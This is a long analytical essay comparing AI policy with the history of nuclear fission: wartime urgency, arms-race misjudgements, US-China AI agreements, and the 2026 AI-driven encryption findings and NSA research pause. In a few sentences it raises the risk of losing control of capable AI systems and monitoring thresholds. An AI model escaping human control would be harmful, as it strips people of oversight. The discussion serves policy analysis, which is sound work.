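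These delays are better evidence of sincerity than the calls for legislation. A company that delays its own model takes the loss alone, while a law would also hold back its rivals, so a company in the lead could support one without giving up its position. The lawsuit has also made it riskier for executives to speak about catastrophe, because anything they say may now appear in a complaint. That risk makes future warnings more credible, but it may also persuade some executives to stop giving them.

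OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its words than Anthropic's is. Brockman signed the November memo on shared limits, and he is among the largest donors to the network that spent $8 million against an author of New York's AI safety law. Brockman may want strong national rules while opposing state ones. But officials should give the memo less weight until OpenAI supports a specific bill that would restrict the company.

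Sacks's objection about costs is worth considering whatever Amodei's motives are. A legislature can address much of it by exempting small firms, and California's law already applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, and such an exemption may leave those out.

The two readings are also compatible, because a person can be frightened of a technology and still want to sell it. Officials don't need to settle which motive is stronger before acting on Amodei's proposal for evaluators with the same access as employees. The evaluators can expose exaggeration or confirm that the companies are telling the truth, so the government won't have to rely on the seller's word. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Without a law, Anthropic or a less willing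 company could send them away when their findings became inconvenient.

### More than one letter

Frisch and Peierls's calculation did more than Einstein's letter because it was an exact technical claim that a government could give to its own experts. Governments can also give claims about AI to their experts, and they have already reacted quickly to private reports about encryption. Amodei's warning about botnets is similar in some ways, because he specified a mechanism and a time frame, and government testers could try parts of it on a simulated network.

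OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, to decide when a model reaches a threshold. But OpenAI also thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the model does, and perplexity, though exact, does not show that.

The case for persistence also applies to AI, as long as advocates return with something new. Szilard approached the British military, Fermi, Roosevelt and the Uranium Committee over about six years. Repeating his warning did not get him a bomb programme, and the British case succeeded only after physicists had a new argument about uranium-235. The AI companies' appeals have at least become more specific. In June they called for a coalition, and in November for a power to block training. If the next appeal adds nothing new, officials may start to treat the appeals as routine.

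An ally inside government may be the hardest thing to find. In Britain, Burnham has taken up the cause himself. But in the United States, Sacks, an opponent of the companies, co-chairs the president's main council on science, roughly the position from which Bush helped the physicists. The companies' best chance of an American ally may be in Congress, where the Democrats have just won control and many of them want to regulate AI.

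Roosevelt gave Bush the go-ahead 26 months after the date on Einstein's letter, and most of what persuaded him had come from Britain in the meantime. An advocate who believes that the letter alone was enough will work hard on choosing signatories and have no plan for the two years after sending theirs.

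## What the war did, and whether rivalry does the same

Between Einstein's letter and Roosevelt's go-ahead, Germany conquered France and invaded the Soviet Union. By October 1941 Roosevelt didn't need scientists to give him reasons to want a bomb. The war helped the American programme in several different ways, and AI may have some of these advantages without the others. People who compare AI with fission often miss this when they reduce the war's effects to "urgency" and ask whether competition with China is urgent enough to have the same effect.

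### What the war supplied

The war gave American officials a rival to fear. Germany already had a fission project, and in 1940 its forces captured the world's main heavy water plant, in Norway.

The war also imposed a deadline, because a bomb finished after the war could not help to win it. The Army therefore spent more money to save time, developing a uranium-235 bomb and a plutonium bomb side by side and working on several methods of separating isotopes at once. According to Ord, the uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium one and produced fewer bombs. But both bombs were ready in time, and American aircraft dropped one of each within three days. Ord attributes this partly to good scheduling, since the managers could put more money into whichever bomb was falling behind.

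They could do so because the war had loosened budgets. Ord calculates that the programme cost about as much as nine days of American war spending. The United States spent 2.9 times as much on clothing for the war and 1.3 times as much on small-arms ammunition. In 1939 the federal government had spent only about $9 billion, so the programme would have taken a fifth of a peacetime year's budget.

Roosevelt did not need to be very confident in the physics, because so much was already at stake. The war cost the country $296 billion. If victory was worth at least that much to him, a $1.83 billion bomb was a good investment as long as it raised the chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points.

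Scientists who had resisted secrecy in the spring of 1939 accepted it once their countries were at war, and the US government then took it further than they had intended. In October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that British scientists were advising on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided that American scientists should not do the same, and Bush instructed them to build the bomb without discussing policy. Ord notes from Bush's diaries that Bush especially wanted to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who had helped make the case for the bomb.

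Finally, the war settled what uranium research was for. In 1940 it might have led to a submarine engine, a power station or a bomb, and the Uranium Committee spent much of its time on uses other than the bomb. From 1942 even reactors were mainly a way to make plutonium for bombs. Officials could judge any proposal by asking whether it would produce a bomb sooner.

### Countries that the war slowed down

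Germany was fighting the same war and had known about fission for longer than anyone, but in June 1942 its leaders decided against a crash programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers for other things. Their estimate was quite good, since the Americans, with far greater resources, took just over three years from that date.

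A deadline therefore helps a new technology only if officials think it can be ready in time. In late 1942 Bush expected production to begin in about two years, and the American programme grew enormously. In Germany, a slightly longer estimate helped end the chance of a large programme. Errors by German physicists also contributed. They were mistaken about graphite and, according to Ord, seem never to have considered a bomb using fast neutrons.

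The Soviet Union had even more reason to fear Germany than the United States did, but the German invasion of June 1941 set its fission programme back because the government gave the work a much lower priority while fighting for survival. Its best information, a stolen summary of the MAUD report, reached Moscow that September, when the country had the fewest resources to spare. The programme regained moderate support only in 1943, when it had a couple of tonnes of uranium and needed about 50 for a graphite reactor. Japan, which was not fighting an invader at home, had expanded its programme to about 100 researchers in 1941, several times the Soviet number in 1943.

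War sped up commitment in the United States because the country also had money, scientists and factories to spare, and no enemy army on its soil. A government in more immediate danger spends what it has on weapons it can use within months.

### Racing a project that had stopped

The German decision also raises doubts about the American one. By late 1942 the United States had spent less than 1 per cent of the bomb's eventual cost, so it spent nearly all the money after its main rival had decided not to compete.

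American and British leaders did not know this, and they made little effort to find out. Ord is surprised that they spied so little on the German programme, since fear of it was a main reason for their own and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the heavy water plant in Norway. The United States did not send agents ahead of its troops to learn what the Germans had until after D-Day, in June 1944.

By then the programme no longer depended on fear of a German bomb. In the autumn of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, and he left Los Alamos. He was the only scientist who resigned for that reason, although others there could have learned the same thing. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was going. The following year James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, argued to Szilard for using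 the bomb on the grounds that the country had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote that the "missile gap" of the late 1950s had been as unfounded as the fear of a German crash programme. American intelligence had predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. RAND analysts worked seventy-hour weeks on how to prevent a surprise attack, and the United States hurried to build missiles of its own. A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. On Ellsberg's argument, both races mainly brought dangerous weapons forward, by about five years for the missiles and perhaps a decade for the bomb.

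The Soviet Union made a similar error in the 1970s. Its leaders assumed the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and they built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had already closed the American one.

Fear of Germany was still reasonable when Roosevelt acted on it. In October 1941 the German decision was eight months away, and Germany had the physicists, a military project and the heavy water. The possible loss was so large that even a small chance of a German bomb justified spending nine days of the war budget. This defence holds up well for 1941 and 1942 but is much weaker for 1944, when better spying could have shown that there was no race. The estimate of a decade is also largely a guess, since the war with Japan and the rivalry with Stalin would have given the United States other reasons to build a bomb.

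Governments have also underestimated their rivals. After 1945 the United States expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build a bomb, but it took four. Officials therefore cannot safely assume that a rival is behind without investigating.

### China as the rival

American officials see China as a rival in AI. President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The treasury secretary thinks American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

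The size of that lead depends on what one measures. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips. But the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones on tests of hacking. An official could quote the first figure to reassure people or the second to alarm them.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that a rival's progress in AI is harder to observe than a nuclear test. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet test. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. A country that built superintelligence would leave no such particles to collect, and might not be sure what it had built.

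In one respect, though, American officials can learn more about a rival's progress than they could in 1942. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published the weights of powerful models, so an American laboratory can download and test them. Nobody could have done that with a German reactor. The tests show only the minimum that Chinese companies can do, because a company may be withholding a better model, but even that much information about the German program would have been valuable to Bush.

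Coming second in a race to AGI might also matter less than coming second to the bomb would have in 1945. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a rival that has well-protected nuclear weapons. The attacker could not rehearse destroying them all at once, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep its systems off any network. If Fearon is right, neither the United States nor China faces the kind of defeat that a German monopoly on the bomb would have meant.

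But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that a government that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, even if that advantage was technically impossible. An imaginary AI gap could therefore do more harm than the imaginary missile gap, which led mainly to more missiles.

### Haste without a war

AI companies set their deadlines mostly in response to one another, because a company that releases a model late may lose customers to a competitor that released sooner. They have no deadline like the end of a war. The Manhattan Project's contractors, by contrast, worked for Groves and did not compete to sell the first bomb.

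Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that this rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as the systems become more capable, ranging from faulty consumer products to catastrophic security failures. A company bears the whole burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with everyone else. Commercial rivalry therefore makes companies hurry even when no government has asked them to, and the same companies can also cite competition with China as a reason not to make them slow down.

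Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. A faster race would shorten that period, provided it was also more transparent. That is hard to achieve because racing companies and governments have good reasons to hide their progress. Without transparency, a faster race gives each side less time to correct a mistaken estimate of the other, so Brundage's argument is stronger for now.

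AI companies can raise money without a war, but AI lacks the single purpose that the war gave uranium. When Trump met Xi in November, he proposed closer cooperation on agricultural products, energy and super intelligence, his preferred term for AI, according to the Chinese state news agency's account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026). No American official in 1942 would have proposed working with Germany on the atomic bomb. AI is a weapon, a product and a research tool at once, so an official can't judge a proposal only by whether it will help to beat the rival.

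The United States fought a war against Iran in 2026, but that war could not do for AI what the Second World War did for fission. Iran was not a serious competitor in AI, so defeating it did not depend on building a better frontier model. The US armed forces had also been using AI to sort surveillance footage since before ChatGPT existed, and armed forces that already have AI products have more reason to ask what a system can do this week than what its successors could do in three years.

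The war had an indirect effect through relations with China. In May, Wang (2026) wrote in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the war had put new strain on ties between Washington and Beijing, and that the two sides might struggle to agree on military AI when Trump visited. By September, their list of understandings included Iran, but that entry covered nuclear weapons and shipping tolls. A separate entry on AI did not mention armed forces.

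### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

That list came from Xi's state visit to the United States on 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' published versions of the outcome on AI. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

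The texts match closely, except that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's list, published the next day, calls it AI throughout. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be careful with any American account of what China has agreed to when there is no Chinese text to compare it with.

Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to report. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, nobody could tell from the published wording whether Washington had to call Beijing.

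Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and much less of what they reportedly agreed there is on paper.

| Meeting | Subject | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House statement |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Published texts from both governments |
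| Washington, September 2026 | Memorandum on military crisis communication | Chinese list, as something still to be concluded |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Keeping AI under human control | Chinese account, as Xi's position |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |

Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions on CNBC the day after the meeting. In Yang and Wang's account, Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention military decisions. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, which might eventually cover military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a further agreement on guardrails without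 describing them. Trump came out against global AI regulation the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should start without a human. The first version would require a person to take part in choosing even a single target, while the second would allow an AI system to carry out small strikes alone. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

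Even a written promise might leave a large gap. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, cited by the Modern War Institute, objects that countries rarely define what keeping humans "in the loop" means. They often leave unclear whether people must also assess the early warnings on which a decision depends. A general could personally approve every launch while relying solely on an AI system's warning that an attack was under way.

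Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quoted it from an official statement. Two years later the subject was broader, but less of it was on record. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them an early chance to put what Bessent described in writing.

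### Why rivalry can mean less control

The governments of the two most powerful countries are already aware of AI. Their leaders discussed it in person twice in three months, whereas an economist had to tell Roosevelt about fission. Rivalry also encourages spending, because both governments want their own companies to stay ahead. But it has not given the American government the control over AI research that the war gave it over the bomb.

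In 1942 fear of Germany led the government to take charge, because nobody else could pay for the plants. AI companies can pay for their own facilities, so fear of China gives officials a reason to leave them alone, since any rule that slows them down might help China. The lesson that a feared rival brings state control therefore fails the transfer test, because fear produced control only when the state was also the only possible builder.

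Rivalry has produced binding rules of another kind. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms could rent. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip they could buy with a licence. These rules limit what Chinese companies can train, but they don't give American officials any information about what American companies have trained.

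Appeals to wartime urgency can also hide a difference in the danger. A German bomb was dangerous because Germany would have it, so finishing first removed most of the danger. If the makers of a very capable AI system can lose control of it, the winner of the race is in danger too, and an official who thinks only about the rival will overlook that risk. Suppose that hurrying cuts the chance that a rival wins from 30 to 20 per cent, but raises the chance of losing control from 5 to 10 per cent. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if the rival's victory would be more than half as bad as the loss of control.

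The bomb carried one risk of this kind, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. American physicists could study it by calculation before the first test. In Germany, Werner Heisenberg could not rule it out, which was reportedly one of the reasons for not going ahead. The Americans gave far less thought to what would happen after the war, partly because Bush had told the people best able to think about it to keep to their work. Ord considers this a large mistake and suggests that Roosevelt could have asked the scientists for written advice without being obliged to follow it.

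A government in a hurry over AI could do the same with little effort, and could ask for a second paper on what its rival has built. Officials who want to skip a safety test because of China should be able to produce both papers. Anyone can download some of China's best models, so these officials have less excuse for not checking what China has built than the Allies had with Germany.

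## AI findings on encryption in 2026: secrecy and state control return

Most lessons from fission have applied poorly to AI so far. The best counterevidence comes from the second half of 2026, when AI companies made discoveries in private, reported them to the American government and kept the details out of print. By most accounts, they also stopped the research because an intelligence agency asked them to. Szilard had wanted much the same for fission in 1939, apart from the halt to research.

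The discoveries concerned encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption protects bank logins, private calls and even a city's electrical grid, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and apparently very hard in the other. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because people have looked for shortcuts for decades and failed, so a machine that is very good at mathematics is an obvious threat.

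### Published papers and unpublished weaknesses

Two sets of AI findings became public within a few days of each other, and many people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind much of post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to withstand quantum computers, according to the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, and governments want them to replace the encryption now in use. Anthropic's papers include a new quantum attack on certain lattices. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, writes that threatening today's systems this way would take quantum computing of "astronomical proportions" (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

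The other findings are unpublished and concern encryption already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but the companies said that they pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Neither company named the affected algorithms.

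*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) adds that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, they are roughly where the physicists were in 1941, with an argument that something can be done but no demonstration.

### From summer to December

At least three companies told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on this kind of mathematics. According to VandeHei, they were Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American secrets, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former American AI safety institute. The conversations had been going on since the summer, and the matter stayed secret for months.

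The possibility that AI could break encryption was never secret. On 9 September, Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely. In October, Schneier (2026) disagreed in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* with the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had been writing pessimistically about AI's potential for code-breaking. Schneier was more hopeful because cryptographers tend to over-engineer their systems. Anyone could follow this debate without knowing that a few companies had new evidence, just as newspaper readers could follow the debate about fission in 1939.

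The government went public on 2 December, when the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately and called the AI discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies assured a wider audience that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports both statements. They conflict less than they seem to, because a military secret may have to last for decades, and spies can store it encrypted until they can read it. Eight technology companies backed the government's call, although VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the AI companies had expected.

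About five months passed between the first private reports and the public warning, compared with two years between Sachs's first meeting with Roosevelt and Bush's briefing. The government had two advantages that Roosevelt lacked. It could judge the findings itself, since the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. It also already had a remedy. President Trump had signed an executive order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, so officials only needed to tell people to hurry.

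### Who stopped, and when

The public accounts of the pause don't agree. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the request was several weeks old by then. VandeHei says the administration asked "the labs" to pause and that it is unclear whether all of them did.

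Reuters is more definite, citing two unnamed people who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused their work. The Jerusalem Post ran the same report as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google's work stopped in November, and Anthropic's has been on hold since October, according to one of the two people. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, repeats those dates but also puts the order to halt in the week of the public warning, which can't be right if the companies had stopped in October and November at the NSA's request. An informal request in the autumn, followed by firmer instructions, would explain most of the differences.

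Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and described it in the present tense. They may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing to test models. Anthropic published the lattice papers a month or more after its work reportedly went on hold, so the hold either did not cover that research or began after it was finished.

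### Review of unreleased models

The Axios report that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models also comes from VandeHei. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and does not know why officials keep it hidden.

In August, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA was taking a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing models, although the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were in it. So far only one journalist, citing unnamed sources, has reported that the government went further and rejected a model. But voluntary arrangements can be very effective. Breit's committee had no legal power over American physics journals in 1940, yet within weeks it controlled everything they published on fission. A company that sells to the government and wants its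 goodwill may treat an NSA objection as final.

The NSA is considering stricter rules for cryptography and has sent proposals to AI companies. According to Reuters, people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive work, the NSA might get a first look at any significant finding, and companies might have to stop commercial users from searching for weaknesses in algorithms. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists what remains unknown, including whether the proposals would become formal rules, who would enforce them and how widely they would apply. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. In the 1990s it tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and failed.

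Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that code-breaking research is a "huge national security issue" and that the government is right to decide who sees what and when.

### The steps of 1940

The events follow those of fission closely.

| Step | Fission | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Private discovery | Frisch and Peierls estimate the critical mass of uranium-235, early 1940 | Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses while testing unreleased models, 2026 |
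| Voluntary disclosure | Oliphant sends their memorandum to Tizard | The companies tell the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Withheld publication | Breit's committee holds back sensitive papers from June 1940 | The companies withhold their methods and the dates of discovery |
| State review | Control passes to Bush, then to the Army | The NSA considers clearances and a first look at findings |

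The comparison with fission holds here because the reason for secrecy is the same. Physicists stopped publishing on fission because an enemy could have used the results in a war, and a foreign intelligence service that learned how to exploit the weaknesses AI has found in encryption could eventually read other countries' secrets.

Breit's committee released harmless papers and held back the rest. Similarly, according to *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026), Anthropic shared its lattice findings privately in November before publishing them, while the more sensitive findings stayed secret. Experts told Reuters that a clearance rule would probably shut out many of the companies' foreign researchers, in some cases from work they had done themselves. Thomson got round a similar ban by making Frisch and Peierls consultants, and the NSA might need to do the same.

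Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, understands in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the outside experts who know about the findings have had to promise secrecy. If they speak publicly, they risk losing access to the most important event of their careers. Soghoian would rather the government brief cryptographers and let them talk.

But the NSA has asked the companies to do less research, or at least to have fewer people doing it, and nobody asked that of American physicists in 1940. Breit stopped them from publishing, but they kept working, and once the government took over the secrecy it also paid for much more research. The NSA's own mathematicians may be continuing the work, in which case the difference is smaller than it appears.

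### Where the resemblance ends

Several companies made rapid progress at about the same time. Fission also had near-simultaneous discoveries, but far fewer people arrived at the decisive idea, a fast-neutron bomb of nearly pure uranium-235. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Still, when two companies separately find serious flaws within a few months, a third is more likely to do so.

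The findings are mathematics, so a thief would need little else to use them. A spy who stole the bomb's design in 1943 still had to find a country willing to build isotope separation plants. Someone who stole a method of attacking encryption would need computing power, perhaps a great deal, but large states already have it.

Potential victims can also defend themselves. Frisch and Peierls saw no effective reply to a German bomb except a British one, whereas the owner of a vulnerable computer system can install encryption based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their vulnerable encryption several years from now and have moved the date to the first half of 2027. But new encryption can't protect information copied before it was installed, and the NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later. Some devices also have cryptographic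 checks built into their hardware, so their owners may have to replace the whole device.

The public found out so soon mainly because a defence exists. The Allies could keep the bomb secret until August 1945 because nobody outside the project had to do anything about it. Encryption has millions of owners, who will not replace it unless someone tells them to. But when the American government issued its warning on 2 December, it also told every rival that there were weaknesses worth looking for. It evidently decided that defenders would gain more from the news than attackers.

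Partial disclosure also did harm. Rumours spread, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20 per cent of its value, according to Wheatley. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that Briggs ran, is responsible for the civilian standards, but Soghoian found that its one short statement, on 3 December, did not say which algorithms were affected. He worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption without enough testing and bring down important systems.

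### Whether to restrict the research

Supporters of restriction fear theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials think China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, and restricting their research would leave less to steal. Officials also want time to replace the old encryption before anyone can attack it.

How much a pause helps depends on how long the information has to stay secret. If replacing the old encryption takes *y* years, and information sent just before the change must stay secret for another *x* years, a spy who has stored that information can read it in time if a working attack arrives in less than *x* + *y* years. For a bank login, *x* is close to zero, so delaying an attack until the bank has changed its encryption solves most of the problem, but a delay of a few months makes almost no difference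 to a diplomatic secret that must last twenty years. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause with an end date, but a much weaker one for permanent controls.

A pause also increases *z* only if everyone capable of finding an attack observes it. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", Soghoian told Reuters. The cryptographer Matt Blaze had already written on 30 November that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers" (Blaze, 2026). Some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. One of Reuters' sources described Anthropic's researchers as extremely frustrated, and the worry is that Chinese companies will catch up during the pause. That worry may be a little overstated. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the pause covers only cryptography, so the companies can still improve their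 models in general and return to code-breaking with better ones.

Defenders need the research too. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed if researchers can't look for flaws. The lattice papers are an example. Organisations worldwide are about to move to post-quantum encryption, much of which relies on lattices, so they need to know now whether it is sound. A ban on AI code-breaking would have stopped Anthropic from testing this encryption. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts agree that controls on research would harm national security.

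Goldwasser takes a position between the NSA's and unrestricted disclosure. She wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate more closely, and to take care when disclosing any finding that threatens systems in use. But she opposes slowing down discovery. She argues that people should trust a cryptographic system only after it has survived determined attacks, and that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument does not depend on her commercial interest in the subject, which she discloses at the top of the article, as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

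Her distinction is close to Szilard's plan of 1939, in which laboratories would have continued their experiments and shared the results privately. It works less well against theft, because an unpublished discovery can still leak. The dispute therefore depends largely on how long a rival would take to find the same weakness without help. If a rival would need ten years, a stolen finding would be a disaster and a pause might be justified. If it would take only six months, theft brings the danger forward by six months at most, and defenders lose more by not looking. Nobody outside the companies and the government can estimate this time well, but the separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that it is short. On that evidence, Goldwasser has the better argument, and giving the NSA a first look would be easier to defend than a broad clearance rule.

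Giving the NSA a first look at the findings would raise a problem the physicists did not have. They wanted their governments to have a weapon, whereas the companies want the weaknesses fixed, and the NSA, which spies on foreign communications, may prefer to leave some of them in place. Wheatley reports that Soghoian told Reuters outsiders can't tell which of the agency's two roles takes priority. If the weaknesses have always existed, the NSA may already know about some of them, which is a good reason to give NIST or another civilian body the findings at the same time.

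### The capabilities that fit the pattern

The history of fission is a good guide to how a government reacts to an AI capability if that capability is narrow, experts can check it, and intelligence agencies have a direct use for it. Code-breaking meets all three conditions. Customers don't buy AI models to attack encryption, so a company can stop that work without losing much revenue. The NSA's mathematicians can check a claimed weakness for themselves, as Thomson's group checked the critical mass. The agency also wants to have any code-breaking method and keep it from its rivals, so it had strong reason to respond.

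Other dangerous capabilities fit the comparison with fission less well. The hacking ability of models like Mythos can be checked and is useful to spies, but it is hard to separate from the skill at writing and repairing software that companies sell. The risk that people will lose control of an AI system is broad, hard to check and of no use to intelligence agencies. A warning about that risk will probably not produce the same response as the encryption findings.

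A particular weakness in encryption can stay secret, but the ability to find one comes from general mathematical skill, which AI companies are improving as fast as they can. Nolan (2026) reports in *‘This isn’t over’* that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, regards the December scare as only the start. The NSA's proposed limits on commercial users might stop people from using American models to attack widely used encryption, but they would do little about a model someone has already downloaded.
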